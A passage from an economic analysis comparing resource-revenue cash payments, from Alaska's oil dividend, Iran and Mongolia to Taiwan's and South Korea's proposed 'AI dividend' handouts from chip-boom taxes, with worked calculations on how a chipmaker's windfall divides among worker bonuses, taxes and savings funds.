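| 2025 | $1,000 | Legislature |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Legislature, with $200 of energy relief |

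The 2022 payment was high because a jump in oil prices had filled the state treasury, so the dividend now follows the state's budget more closely than the fund's earnings. In 2026 nearly 600,000 people qualified, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), so the $1,000 dividend cost about $0.6 billion. Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026) reports that $4.0 billion was withdrawn from the fund that year. The dividend took 15 percent of that, and most of the rest pays for public services.

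Politicians have found it hard to restore the old dividend. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to pay it in full. The next year he vetoed more than $400 million of spending, including a large part of the state university's funding, and backed down on much of it after protests and a campaign to remove him from office.

Keithley, who campaigns for the dividend, argues in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (2026) that cutting the dividend to fund the government hurts middle- and lower-income families most. The arithmetic supports him, because cutting each person's dividend by $1,000 takes $4,000 from a family of four, which is 10 percent of a $40,000 income and 1 percent of a $400,000 income. An income tax that raised the same amount would take more from the richer family, and workers who live in other states would pay some of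 it. But the poorer family also uses the schools that the money pays for, so the full comparison depends on what the state would otherwise cut.

Inflation is a slower threat to the fund. The constitution protects the principal's dollar amount but not its purchasing power, so legislators have to top it up from earnings. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that for a second year they moved no earnings into the principal. If this continued for ten years with 3 percent inflation, the principal would lose about a quarter of its purchasing power, not counting new royalties.

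### Work, poverty and inequality in Alaska

Everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, so researchers can't compare recipients with similar Alaskans who don't get it. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) built a "synthetic Alaska" from a mix of other states, weighted to match Alaska's employment rate, ages, schooling and industries between 1977 and 1981. For employment, the mix consisted of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota.

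From 1982 to 2014, Alaska's employment rate differed by an average of only 0.1 percentage points from that of the mix of other states used for comparison. Jones and Marinescu repeated the comparison 1,836 times for imaginary dividends, introduced in other states or in Alaska in a different year. The gap was bigger than the real one in about 94 percent of these tests. However, the share of Alaskans with part-time jobs rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent, with the largest increase among married women.

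Studies of lottery winners suggest that the dividend should have lowered employment by 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think it also created jobs, because people spent it in local shops and services, and that this offset the loss. This is plausible, but their results are consistent with anything from a 3-point fall in employment to a 3.3-point rise, which rules out a collapse in work but not the modest decline that the lottery research predicts. Feinberg and Kuehn (2018) compared Alaskans with one another and found that people worked fewer hours when their household's dividend was larger, but their method leaves out any jobs that the spending created. The average family received about $3,900 a year, so neither study shows what people would do with a dividend they could live on.

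Alaska's dividend reduces poverty. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey, of the University of Alaska Anchorage, estimated in 2016 that it kept between 15,000 and 25,000 people above the poverty line each year, with particularly large effects among Alaska Natives in rural areas, where jobs are scarce and food and fuel are expensive. In a 2017 survey that Jones and Marinescu cite, 40 percent of Alaskans said the dividend had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives.

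The evidence on inequality is mixed. Kozminski and Baek (2017) studied Alaskan income data over time and found that larger dividends were associated with greater inequality, although an equal payment should narrow the gap between incomes. Richer households may have invested the money while poorer ones spent it. This is weaker evidence than the household data on poverty because it comes from a single state over a few decades in which oil wages and federal taxes also changed.

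### Iran's shrinking payment

Iran used to share its oil wealth by selling fuel at home for far less than it would have fetched abroad. Households that used the most fuel, mostly richer ones, gained the most. In December 2010 the government steeply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread. In exchange, it paid heads of households 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45, for each member, covering nearly everyone in the country.

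The payments came to 29 percent of the median household's income, according to the economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei, who found no evidence that people worked less overall. This is stronger evidence than Alaska's that a dividend need not discourage work, because the payments were much larger relative to income.

But the government had promised more than the higher prices brought in, and it borrowed from the central bank to cover part of the gap. International sanctions then cut Iran's oil exports and the rial's value. The payment stayed at 455,000 rials while consumer prices more than doubled by 2014, and by the end of the decade it bought about a fifth of what it had at first. Because oil sells for dollars, a payment set as a share of oil revenue would have risen in rials as the currency fell, at least for the oil Iran could still export.

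The Center for Global Development has described Iran's transfers as a successful way to phase out fuel subsidies. Inflation also undid much of the phase-out, because the government set fuel prices in rials. When it raised the price of petrol sharply in November 2019, large protests broke out and the security forces killed hundreds of people.

### Mongolia's election promises

Mongolia has large deposits of copper, coal and gold. In the 2004 election campaign, one of its two main parties promised 10,000 tugriks (about $8) a month for every child. The two parties then formed a coalition and paid 3,000 tugriks to poor families with at least three children. High copper prices and a new windfall tax on mining let them extend the payment to all children from 2006.

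In Mongolia in 2008, one party promised every citizen 1 million tugriks, and the other called this unaffordable, then promised 1.5 million. Keeping the second promise would have cost 65 percent of that year's national income, according to *Resources-to-Cash* (Yeung and Howes, 2015). Copper prices crashed a few months later, and the government had to borrow from the IMF, which made it agree to drop untargeted payments. Prices recovered in 2009, and the promises resumed. From 2010 a new Human Development Fund paid all citizens, and in 2011 the rate was 21,000 tugriks (about $17) a month.

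The payments helped the poor a great deal while they lasted. In 2011 they raised spending by 70 percent among the poorest tenth of Mongolians and by 5 percent among the richest tenth. Yeung and Howes estimate that without the payments, 47 percent of people would have been below the lower of two poverty lines that year, instead of 34 percent. They assume that people spent all the money and worked as much as before.

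However, the fund paid out nearly 800 billion tugriks in 2011 and collected only about 300 billion in mining taxes and dividends. It covered the difference with loans and advance payments from mining companies. In 2012 the state coal company Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi transferred $310 million to the fund, which left the company technically insolvent. In mid-2012 the government stopped the universal payments and went back to paying only for children. The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia's Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments* (2020) reports that the fund left debts of more than 1 trillion tugriks. Its successor, which was supposed to save mining revenue for future generations, did not clear them until 2019.

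Mongolia's parliament has twice banned parties from promising cash from minerals in their election platforms, but governments could still hand out money in other ways. Shortly before the 2020 election, the government raised the child payment fivefold, citing the pandemic. It had also given each citizen 1,072 shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi in 2011, and the company paid its shareholders up to $34 each in 2020. A citizens' movement named after the 1,072 shares demanded open meetings and detailed accounts. The movement is some of the best evidence that a dividend gives people a reason to watch the money, although the state still owned almost 85 percent of the company and made the decisions.

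Since 2024 Mongolia has credited part of mining companies' dividends to a savings account for each citizen, who can use the money for health care, education and housing. Each account held 138,900 tugriks, or roughly $40, by the end of the first year, according to the Ministry of Labour and Social Protection's *MNT 131 billion Allocated to Citizens' Individual Savings Accounts* (2025). The payments depend on company profits, so the government can't easily promise more than the mines earn.

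### Why Alaska's dividend lasted

Suppose a country of 10 million people earns $1 billion a year from minerals for five years, $0.2 billion a year for the next five, and then nothing. It could pay out half of each year's revenue, promise everyone a fixed amount as Iran and Mongolia did (here, $50 a year), or save half of the revenue and pay out only what the savings earn. In the table, the savings earn 4 percent a year after inflation.

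| Dividend per person | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 10 | Year 11 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the year's revenue | $50 | $50 | $10 | $10 | 0 |
| Fixed promise | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50, if the state can borrow |
| Earnings on savings | 0 | $8 | $10 | $12 | $12 |

The fixed promise costs $0.5 billion a year, so from the sixth year it exceeds the country's entire mineral income. The government then has to borrow, print money or break its promise, and Iran and Mongolia between them did all three. A dividend from savings can't cause that problem, because legislators can only share out money the investments have already earned.

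The saved dividend is much smaller, though, and its total payments don't overtake those under the first rule until year 29. Poor or elderly people could reasonably prefer the $50. Waiting was easier for Alaska because it was already fairly rich and the state still had most of its oil revenue for other purposes.

Alaska's constitution has kept legislators from spending the fund's principal, whereas Mongolia's law combined saving and spending in one fund and limited neither. Alaska's dividend has had less protection than the principal because its formula is set by ordinary law. In 1999, 83 percent of Alaska's voters rejected using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government. The result deterred politicians from doing so for years, but once the state's other savings ran low, legislators stopped following the dividend formula that was still in law.

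### Schools and clinics instead of cash

The strongest objection to all these dividends is that governments could do more good with the money. A family can't buy a clinic with $50 a person, but a government can build many with $500 million. People also buy too few vaccinations for themselves, because much of the benefit goes to their neighbours. *Lifting the Resource Curse*, a 2009 briefing by the charity Oxfam, argues for fair taxes, health care for everyone and better schools, and calculates that Angola could raise its health spending eight- to tenfold.

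In opinion polls that Yeung and Howes cite, Mongolians' support for direct payments fell from about 20 percent to about 10 percent between 2008 and 2014. Roughly four times as many people wanted the state to invest the money or spend it on long-term needs such as health and education.

In reply, Moss and Majerowicz (2013), in *Oil-to-Cash Won't Work Here! Ten Common Objections*, ask what would otherwise happen to the money. In Uganda in the early 1990s, schools received only 13 percent of their central government grants, according to Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson. Even if each dollar that reached a classroom was worth $3 to the pupils, a dollar from the treasury was worth only 39 cents, and parents would have been better off with cash. After newspapers began publishing the amounts, the share that arrived rose above 80 percent, which would make the same dollar worth more than $2.40. Cash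 is therefore a good option where a government can't deliver services, but making the government's accounts public may be a better one.

Nobody has properly tested the claim that dividends improve government, because it depends on taxing part of the money back, which Alaska and Mongolia have never done. Mongolians protested when their payments were late, but that only pressured the government to pay on time, not to spend the rest of its budget better.

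Countries such as Nigeria, where officials waste the most, have the most to gain from paying citizens directly. But Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian's objection to savings funds implies that these countries are also the least able to protect a fund that could keep a dividend going. Rich places with honest accounting can protect such a fund, but their governments can usually also run good schools, so their citizens give up more when the state pays out cash instead.

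## Cash payments from chip taxes in Taiwan and South Korea

Politicians in Taiwan and South Korea have proposed one-time payments out of the boom's tax revenue, although both countries could afford to save their chip taxes and pay a dividend from the earnings, as Alaska does with oil money. Taiwan paid everyone NT$10,000 (about $320) in late 2025, and its parties spent the autumn of 2026 arguing over whether the next payment should be the same or twice as large. South Korea's "national dividend" is still a proposal.

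### Taiwan's first NT$10,000

Taiwan's finance ministry reported in 2025 that tax revenue for 2024 exceeded the budget estimate by a record NT$528.3 billion. The Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, wanted to return the money to the public. The governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) preferred to spend it on welfare, defence and economic development (Taipei Times, 2026). The DPP holds the presidency and the cabinet, but the KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP) together have a majority in the legislature.

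The cabinet drafted a NT$410 billion package to protect the economy from American tariffs. The opposition KMT and TPP removed NT$100 billion for the state power company, added NT$235 billion for cash payments, and passed the revised bill in July 2025 by 60 votes to 44 (Taipei Times, 2025). The cabinet warned that it would have to borrow NT$101.4 billion, the difference between the package's new total of NT$545 billion and the NT$443.6 billion left over from the 2021–2024 budgets. The *Special Statute on Strengthening the Resilience of the Economy* (Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025) allowed the cabinet to use both the surplus and borrowing, and lifted the usual yearly limit on borrowing.

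Two weeks after the vote, a campaign to recall KMT legislators failed. The DPP's secretary-general, Lin Yu-chang, admitted that the cash payment had been a significant issue, according to TVBS News' *Premier drops veto threat against cash handout legislation* (2025). Three days after the recall vote, Premier Cho Jung-tai dropped the idea of sending the law back to the legislature.

Taiwan's payments of NT$10,000 began in November 2025. Citizens, foreigners with permanent residence and the foreign spouses of citizens could collect the money. Most of Taiwan's roughly 800,000 migrant workers, many of whom work in electronics factories, could not. The payment is about a third of a month's pay at the minimum wage. The average TSMC employee's bonus for 2025 was up to 260 times as much.

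### President Lai's "AI dividend"

On 17 August 2026 President Lai Ching-te announced that the 2027 budget would include another NT$10,000 for each person, so that everyone could share the "AI dividend". It would cost NT$235.7 billion, or 6 percent of the central government's expected revenue. Focus Taiwan's *Universal NT$10,000 cash handout to be included in 2027 budget* (2026) gives his reasons. The economy had grown by 14.15 percent in the first half of 2026, and the statistics office expected 11.05 percent for the full year, which would be the fastest growth in 39 years. Lai said people in services, traditional industries and small businesses had not benefited equally. He promised a balanced budget with "effectively no new borrowing".

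The "AI dividend" is less closely linked to chip profits than its name implies. The money comes from general revenue, and no formula ties the payment to the earnings of TSMC or any other company. The sum is the same as in 2025, when the official purpose was to help people cope with tariffs. But the boom made the payment affordable by producing much of the extra revenue.

The KMT accused Lai of a double standard because, when it proposed a NT$10,000 payment in May 2026, the cabinet answered that defence, infrastructure and debt repayment came first, according to Focus Taiwan's *KMT accuses Lai of 'double standard' over NT$10,000 cash handout* (2026). A day later the KMT called for NT$20,000. *KMT urges Lai to double planned cash handout to NT$20,000* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this combined NT$10,000 from the 2026 surplus with the NT$10,000 Lai had promised from the 2027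 budget. Taipei's KMT mayor, Chiang Wan-an, said the smaller payment would be gone after a grocery trip. The DPP suggested that he top it up from the city's own money. The KMT was less enthusiastic about that, and the cities it ran had also declined to pay out their own surpluses in 2025.

### The bill for NT$20,000

The KMT turned its demand into a bill and wanted it passed before the local elections of 28 November. On 16 October the legislature voted 52 to 40 to send it to a second reading without committee review. The party's legislative leader, Fu Kun-chi, argued that tax revenue would exceed the forecast by more than NT$1 trillion in 2026, that the money belonged to the people who had paid it, and that spending it would help businesses outside the technology sector (Taipei Times, *KMT sends NT$20,000 cash handout bill to second reading*, 2026). Fu added that if the excess reached NT$2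 trillion in 2027, the government should pay NT$40,000.

Fu's figures amount to a rule that pays out a little under half of any excess tax revenue. The rule is predictable, but the government would spend the most in years when the economy needs the least help. The excess would also disappear in a chip slump, when households would need the money.

The bill passed on 20 November by 50 votes to 46. All eight TPP legislators voted against it because they wanted a permanent law on cash payments first and opposed borrowing to fund them. The DPP and TPP together had enough seats to outvote the KMT, but 13 DPP members were absent, several of them campaigning for mayor or county magistrate. According to 卡優新聞網's *普發2萬元三讀過關 卓揆若不副署變空包彈* (2026), the act covers every national regardless of income and exempts the payment from tax. The cabinet would have one month after the act took effect to submit a special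 budget, and would have to pay within three months of that budget taking effect.

### Could the government afford it?

The KMT's payment would cost NT$471.4 billion. The KMT and the cabinet disagreed about whether the government had the money, partly because they were counting different funds. The KMT counted the tax that the government was collecting above forecast in 2026. The cabinet counted the NT$85.7 billion surplus left over from 2025 and concluded that it would have to borrow the other NT$386 billion or so. 報新聞's *補發2萬 卓榮泰：行政院做出不副署決定* (2026) quotes the TPP legislator Hsu Chung-hsin as saying that under the Budget Act the government can use only an earlier year's surplus, not an estimate for the current year.

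Hsu's point is partly about timing. If the government did end 2026 with a large surplus, it could borrow to make the payment and repay the debt after closing the year's accounts. Cho's complaint that the KMT was borrowing from later generations would then be too strong.

But the excess may be much smaller by the time the government closes the accounts. Lai Shyh-bao, a KMT legislator, estimated it at NT$800 billion to NT$1 trillion, with half going to local governments. That leaves the central government NT$400–500 billion, and the payment would take nearly all of that or exceed it. On the day the bill passed, the legislature also approved NT$607.6 billion in supplementary spending, including money for the state oil company and for drones. The extra revenue presumably has to cover some of that too.

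Lai's plan also depends on a forecast. The 2027 budget balances only if revenue reaches NT$3.93 trillion, and the legislature's original 2026 budget allowed NT$2.99 trillion in spending. If chip profits fell in 2027, the government could have to borrow for the smaller payment too, though half as much money would be at risk.

### The premier's refusal to sign

The cabinet's other objections were constitutional (許 2026, *立院三讀通過普發2萬特別條例 卓榮泰決定不予副署 政院提三大理由*). The constitution bars legislators from increasing spending in the cabinet's proposed budget, and the cabinet argued that a law ordering it to spend NT$471 billion has the same effect. It also objected that legislators had not consulted it about funding and had passed the bill without committee review or a debate on each article. It argued that paying for present consumption with debt is unfair to future generations, and several constitutional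 judges have treated fairness between generations as an important value.

Cho could act on these objections because the president of Taiwan needs the premier's countersignature to promulgate a law. That signature was a formality until December 2025, when Cho first withheld it. On 17 August 2026, the day Lai announced the AI dividend, the cabinet said Cho would not sign a law creating savings accounts for children. The government would have deposited NT$60,000 a year for each child, and companies could have added tax-free contributions. Focus Taiwan's *Premier Cho declines to countersign child savings legislation* (2026) reports the cabinet's view that such contributions could widen the gap between rich and poor families. But the cabinet's own plan offered NT$5,000 a month for each child, also NT$60,000 a year. The dispute was therefore at least as much about who decides on spending as about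 how much families should get.

Cho followed that precedent on 4 December, when he told the legislature that he would not countersign the NT$20,000 act. It was his eleventh refusal. KMT members had already objected that a premier is not an emperor, and Kharis Templeman, a political scientist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, had called the practice "blatantly unconstitutional" in September. In Focus Taiwan's *Premier defends use of countersignature after U.S. scholar's criticism* (2026), Cho replies that the executive needs some check on the legislature, because a simple majority can override the president's request to reconsider a law. Taiwan's Constitutional Court would normally settle the question, but only eight of its fifteen seats are filled, and the judges disagree about whether five of them can issue a ruling.

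This time Cho probably didn't need the disputed power. 今周刊's *普發2萬三讀後 若綠白聯手覆議可翻盤！白表決前轉向、綠擬循合憲程序反制* (2026) points out that he could have asked the legislature to vote again. The DPP and TPP together had 59 seats, enough to reject the act, and it would also have lapsed if the legislature failed to vote within 15 days. Hsu applauded Cho's announcement in the chamber, but the TPP still criticised Cho for not asking for a second vote, according to 三立新聞網's *不副署普發2萬！白委嗆「要覆議」：別把不副署變成政治鬥爭工具*.

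The cabinet's constitutional argument is also hard to reconcile with its actions in 2025, when legislators added NT$235 billion to that year's law over the cabinet's objections and Cho accepted the change. The government had a far larger surplus to draw on then, but the same separation of powers applied.

### Neither payment is settled

Without Cho's signature, the NT$20,000 act cannot take effect. The NT$10,000 payment is in the 2027 budget, and the cabinet says people will get it before the Lunar New Year holiday in early February if the legislature passes the budget by 5 January. A second round of amendments and talks between the parties are still to come (張, 2026, *立院普發2萬條例 卓揆任內第11度不副署*). The legislature did not pass the 2026 budget until August 2026, after a record delay.

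The fight did not obviously help the KMT, which had offered more. In the November elections the DPP won ten cities and counties and took back Taichung. The KMT won eleven, and its chairwoman apologised for the result. Local elections depend on many things besides a payment, and voters may have doubted that the KMT could deliver it.

Taiwan's parties now disagree about how to handle future surpluses. According to *含普發兩萬任內共11次不副署 卓揆：擋下逾1兆違憲支出* (沈, 2026), the TPP wants to amend the Budget Act so that a surplus goes first to repaying debt, and to write the terms for cash payments into law. The KMT also wants tighter control of borrowing, so that the government can't repay old debt while taking on new debt. Chen Kuan-ting of the DPP would spend any remaining surplus on water pipes and other works in rural areas.

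### Kim Yong-beom's national dividend

South Korea's debate began in May 2026, when Kim Yong-beom, President Lee Jae Myung's policy chief, proposed a "national dividend" from the AI boom. He wanted the state to return part of its excess tax revenue to citizens, without a new tax on chipmakers.

The Seoul stock market fell sharply on 12 May, when investors were hoping the KOSPI would pass 8,000 for the first time. Many people blamed Kim's remark, but brokers also cited overheated chip shares, tension in the Middle East and worries about American inflation (김, 2026, *김용범 정책실장 'AI 세수 환원' 언급에, '팔천피' 눈앞서 급락*). Uncertainty about government policy was one of several causes, and a single day's trading can't show how much it mattered.

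Kim's plan, as stated, gave shareholders little reason to sell, because it would have spent money that the companies already owed in tax. Investors may have feared that a new tax would follow. If a share costs ten times the company's yearly profit and a windfall tax takes a tenth of that profit for two years, the shareholder loses a fifth of one year's profit, or 2 percent of the share price. Only a tax that investors expected to last would justify a much larger fall. The KOSPI later reached its June record, so any damage from Kim's remark did not last.

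Lee Byung-tae, an emeritus professor at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, attacked the idea although he is vice-chair of the president's commission on regulation. According to 박, he called the national dividend the product of a feudal view of the firm and an infringement of the market and of shareholders' rights. That would be a serious objection to a law that made companies hand over profit beyond their taxes, but it is much weaker against a payment from taxes already collected, because governments spend corporate tax on pensions and roads without infringing shareholders' rights. The objection is strongest over the longer term, since voters who receive a dividend every year have a reason to want a higher tax on the companies that pay for it.

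The presidential office took another course and in July announced the Future Fund, which includes no universal payment.

President Lee has long been sympathetic to such payments. As governor of Gyeonggi province he gave 24-year-olds a "youth basic income" of 1 million won a year, and in his first full campaign for president he proposed raising a universal basic income to 1 million won a year by the end of his term. That would cost about 52 trillion won a year. Chip taxes could pay for it in 2027, but before the boom Samsung and SK hynix always paid less than a third of that in tax each year. Lee emphasized basic income much less in his winning 2025 campaign. Soon after he won, his government gave everyone shopping coupons worth at least 150,000 won as a one-time payment to revive spending.

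### The K-Bonus

The idea returned in late 2026 as the "K-Bonus", when Kim Min-seok, chairman of the governing Democratic Party, wrote on social media that the government should consider paying a national dividend from excess tax revenue. The reporter Kim Bo-kyoung gives the economic figures behind his concern. Household income rose 0.8 percent in the year to the third quarter but fell 2.1 percent after inflation. Retail sales dropped 4.2 percent in October, the steepest monthly fall since July 2020. The economy added 139,000 jobs over the year to October, compared with an average of 193,000 in 2025, and the number of young people in work had fallen for 49 months in a row.

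The party's policy chief, Kwon Chil-seung, said he feared that the benefits of growth were not trickling down and that two conglomerates were producing most of the growth in tax revenue. The figures support his first point. Memory plants employ few people relative to their earnings, so exports can reach record highs while the job market is weak.

Analysts estimate the K-Bonus at about 150,000 won a person, the same as the basic coupon of 2025. They took the 7.8 trillion won that ministers may shift between the Future Fund's existing programmes and divided it by the population. A new payment would instead need a supplementary budget, which Kwon has raised as a possibility. The National Assembly could then choose any sum it was willing to fund, so the 150,000 won figure is only a guide.

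A payment of that size would roughly offset one quarter's fall in real income. The average household earned about 5.4 million won a month in 2025, so a 2.1 percent fall costs it about 340,000 won over three months. A two-person household would receive 300,000 won.

The conservative opposition objects that the payment would feed inflation. Its spokesman, Park Choong-kwon, noted that the central bank had just raised its interest rate to 3.25 percent, the third rise in half a year, and said ordinary people would pay through higher prices and interest. The objection is weak given the payment's size, since 7.8 trillion won is about a quarter of one percent of South Korea's yearly output and people would save some of it. But household income rose in money terms and fell after inflation only because prices rose by about 3 percent, so a policy that raises prices even slightly works against its own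 purpose. A smaller payment to poorer households alone would help those who need it most for less money.

Park also called the K-Bonus a "bill sent to future generations" and an attempt to win votes in the next general election. The state could use the money to borrow less, but the same is true of every other programme in the Future Fund.

### Why these are not dividends

None of the Asian payments comes from the earnings of a savings fund, as Alaska's dividend does.

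| Payment | Per person | Total cost | Source of the money | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2025 | NT$10,000 | NT$236 billion | Earlier surpluses and borrowing | Paid from November 2025 |
| Taiwan, cabinet's plan | NT$10,000 | NT$235.7 billion | Expected 2027 revenue | Waiting for the budget |
| Taiwan, KMT's act | NT$20,000 | NT$471.4 billion | 2025 surplus and borrowing | Premier refused to sign |
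| South Korea, K-Bonus | about 150,000 won | about 7.8 trillion won | Excess tax revenue | Proposal without a bill |

The advantage of a single payment over the fixed monthly sums that Iran and Mongolia promised is that the government owes nothing afterward. If memory prices crashed in 2028, neither Taiwan nor South Korea would have to borrow to keep a dividend going. But Taiwan also paid everyone NT$6,000 in 2023, so its next payment would be the third in about four years, and the DPP's legislative leader has said that larger payments are possible if growth continues. People may come to count on the money even though no fund backs it.

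No rule sets the amount, so parties can compete over it. Taiwan's legislature approved the 2025 payment two weeks before the recall vote and the NT$20,000 payment eight days before the local elections. Within a day of Lai's announcement, the KMT moved from NT$10,000 to NT$20,000, which resembles the bidding in Mongolia's 2008 campaign. Taiwan's payments are far smaller relative to income, and Taiwan can afford them much more easily.

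It would be harder to win support for a true dividend because the payments would start so small. If Taiwan saved its NT$235.7 billion and earned 3 percent a year after inflation, it could pay each person about NT$300 (less than $10) a year indefinitely. It would take 33 years for those payments to match what Lai is offering at once. South Korea could pay more, about 75,000 won per person each year (half a K-Bonus), if it kept the Future Fund's 129 trillion won in reserves and spent only the earnings at the same rate of return. But those reserves would then be unavailable to support the budget in a slump.

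Taiwan could fund a dividend from its state fund's stake of about 6 percent in TSMC. At the quarterly rate of NT$6 a share that TSMC paid from its late-2025 profits, the stake yields roughly NT$40 billion a year, or about NT$1,700 a person if split equally. Unlike Lai's AI dividend, the payment would rise and fall with the chip industry's profits. The government would also have to find other funding for whatever the money pays for now.

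## The same windfall shared four ways

A Samsung memory worker's 600 million won and a 150,000 won K-Bonus are hard to compare because they come from different sums and go to very different numbers of people. To compare them using a single sum, suppose AI demand gives a Korean chipmaker with 35,000 staff an extra 100 trillion won of operating profit in one year, before any bonuses. Without the boom the firm would have broken even, so the 100 trillion is its whole profit. SK hynix, with about the same number of staff, expects two and a half times as much profit for 2026. South Korea has about 51.7 million residents.

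### The basic sums

A bonus pool of 10 percent is 10 trillion won, or 286 million won each for about 35,000 workers. SK hynix had 36,150 employees in mid-2026, 2,525 more than a year earlier, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 직원, 상반기에만 평균 1.4억…내년엔 달라질 수도*. That increase would cut each worker's share of the pool from 297 million to 277 million won.

Corporate tax, including the local surtax, takes 27.5 percent of the windfall. The national rate was 24 percent until the end of 2025, according to EY (2026), and the one-point rise, with its surtax, accounts for 1.1 trillion won of the revenue. Before tax credits, the total is 27.5 trillion won, or 532,000 won for each resident if the state pays it all out at once. Local governments receive 2.5 trillion won of that, so the central government alone could pay each resident 484,000 won.

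If the state saves the 27.5 trillion won in a fund that earns 4 percent a year after inflation and spends only the earnings, each resident gets about 21,000 won a year indefinitely. At a 3 percent return, the payment is 16,000 won.

One worker's bonus therefore equals the one-time payments of about 540 residents, and the fund would take 25 years to match a resident's one-time payment.

### How a bonus changes the tax bill

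Because the company deducts bonuses, a 10 trillion won pool leaves 90 trillion to tax and cuts corporate tax from 27.5 to 24.75 trillion. PwC's *Deductions* (2024) notes an exception for bonuses paid as a distribution of accumulated profits. If the law required shareholders to approve profit-linked bonuses, as officials have discussed, it would have to be worded so that the bonuses still counted as pay. Otherwise the company could owe another 2.75 trillion won in tax.

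The workers then pay income tax. In May 2026 the National Tax Service calculated the tax for a married Samsung employee with one child, a salary of 100 million won and a bonus of 600 million. Financial News' *Samsung Electronics Employee Earning 100 Million Won a Year* (2026) reports that the employee's national income tax would rise from 12.7 million to 247.2 million won. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Employee with 100 Million Won Salary* gives the intermediate steps, which also work for a bonus of 286 million won. That bonus raises taxable income from 81 million to 361 million won. Income in that range is taxed at 26.4 to 44 percent, including local tax, according to Forvis Mazars' *Personal taxation in Korea and key considerations*. The tax on the bonus comes to about 116 million won, or 40.5 percent, and the worker keeps 170 million.

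Across 35,000 workers, that is 4.05 trillion won of income tax. The state loses 2.75 trillion of corporate tax, so the union's deal raises total tax by about 1.3 trillion, to 28.8 trillion. The income tax rate in this example, 37 percent before local tax, is close to an estimate by Lim Jae-gyun of KB Securities in Financial News' *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix are keeping Korea afloat* (2026). He expected 16 trillion won of SK hynix bonuses to yield about 6 trillion in income tax, or 37.5 percent.

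Health insurance revenue would also rise. Lee (2026), in *Samsung Electronics’ Massive Bonuses Could Boost National Health Insurance Revenue*, applies the 7.19 percent premium rate to Samsung's bonuses and gets 2.26 trillion won. The same rate on 10 trillion won gives 0.72 trillion won, which employer and workers would split equally, with each worker paying about 10 million won.

The state would have collected much of the extra income tax later anyway. If the company had kept the 10 trillion won, it would have had 7.25 trillion left after corporate tax, and the state normally withholds 15.4 percent of dividends. Had the company paid out all 7.25 trillion as dividends, the state would have collected another 1.1 trillion, and the bonus would have raised total tax by only 0.2 trillion. If it had paid out two-fifths, as Samsung did with its third-quarter profit, the gain in tax would be about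 0.85 trillion. South Korea also charges firms in its biggest conglomerates 20 percent on excess profits that they neither invest nor spend on higher pay, according to PwC's *Taxes on corporate income* (2026). That charge would reduce the gain further if the company had held on to the cash, but a chipmaker building plants as fast as it can is unlikely to do so.

### When the bonus comes in shares

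Workers owe income tax on the market value of shares on the day they receive them, according to 박 of the accounting firm Samil PwC. Small holders of listed shares pay no tax on any gain when they sell, but they get no refund of the income tax if the price has fallen.

Under Samsung's terms, a worker with a bonus of 286 million won would receive shares worth 170 million after tax and could sell a third of them at once. If the share price halved before the worker could sell the rest, the shares would bring in 113 million won in total, slightly less than the 116 million the state would have collected in tax. If the price doubled instead, the worker would keep the entire gain.

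Part of SK hynix's bonus may come as shares delivered in later years. The state would presumably tax the shares at their value on delivery, so it would collect less if the share price fell before then. Cash is better for the first year's budget because the state collects the tax immediately, on a known amount.

### Adding a windfall tax

Now suppose the government charges a 20 percent windfall tax, on top of corporate tax, on the extra profit left after bonuses. The table shows where the 100 trillion won goes.

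| Trillion won | Staff, after income tax | State | Company and its shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax only | 0 | 27.5 | 72.5 |
| 10 percent bonus | 5.9 | 28.8 | 65.3 |
| 20 percent windfall tax | 0 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| Bonus and windfall tax | 5.9 | 46.8 | 47.3 |

With the windfall tax in place, the bonus lowers total tax by 0.7 trillion won instead of raising it. Each 100 won of bonus now saves the company 47.5 won in tax, while the state collects only 40.5 won from the worker. The two amounts are equal at a windfall tax rate of about 13 percent, and above that rate any bonus the union wins reduces total tax revenue.

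The windfall tax would also make managers more willing to settle, because a 10 trillion won bonus would cost shareholders 5.25 trillion won with the tax, compared with 7.25 trillion without it. The government could prevent this by calculating the tax before deducting bonuses, but then the company would owe tax on money it had already paid to its staff.

### Half the profit, then a loss

Suppose the boom year is followed by a year with a profit of 50 trillion won, then a year with a loss of 10 trillion. The table uses the same 10 percent bonus and the same worker.

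| | Profit of 100 trillion won | Profit of 50 trillion won | Loss of 10 trillion won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus per worker before tax | 286 million won | 143 million won | 0 |
| Bonus per worker after tax | 170 million won | 87 million won | 0 |
| Corporate tax plus income tax on the bonus | 28.8 trillion won | 14.3 trillion won | 0 |
| The same with a 20 percent windfall tax | 46.8 trillion won | 23.3 trillion won | 0 |
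| Cash payment per resident, without the windfall tax | 557,000 won | 277,000 won | 0 |
| Yearly payment per resident from a fund that saved the boom year's 28.8 trillion | starts the next year | 22,000 won | 22,000 won |
| Left for the company, without the windfall tax | 65.3 trillion won | 32.6 trillion won | −10 trillion won |

Workers lose half their bonus in the second year and all of it in the third. Samsung's staff would lose theirs sooner, because their agreement pays nothing once the chip division's profit drops below its threshold. In the loss year the worker still earns 100 million won, though SK hynix could postpone up to 3 million of that. Workers don't have to repay earlier bonuses. Over the boom and the loss year together, the company earns 90 trillion won and its staff receive 10 trillion, or 11 percent. Deeper losses would raise that share.

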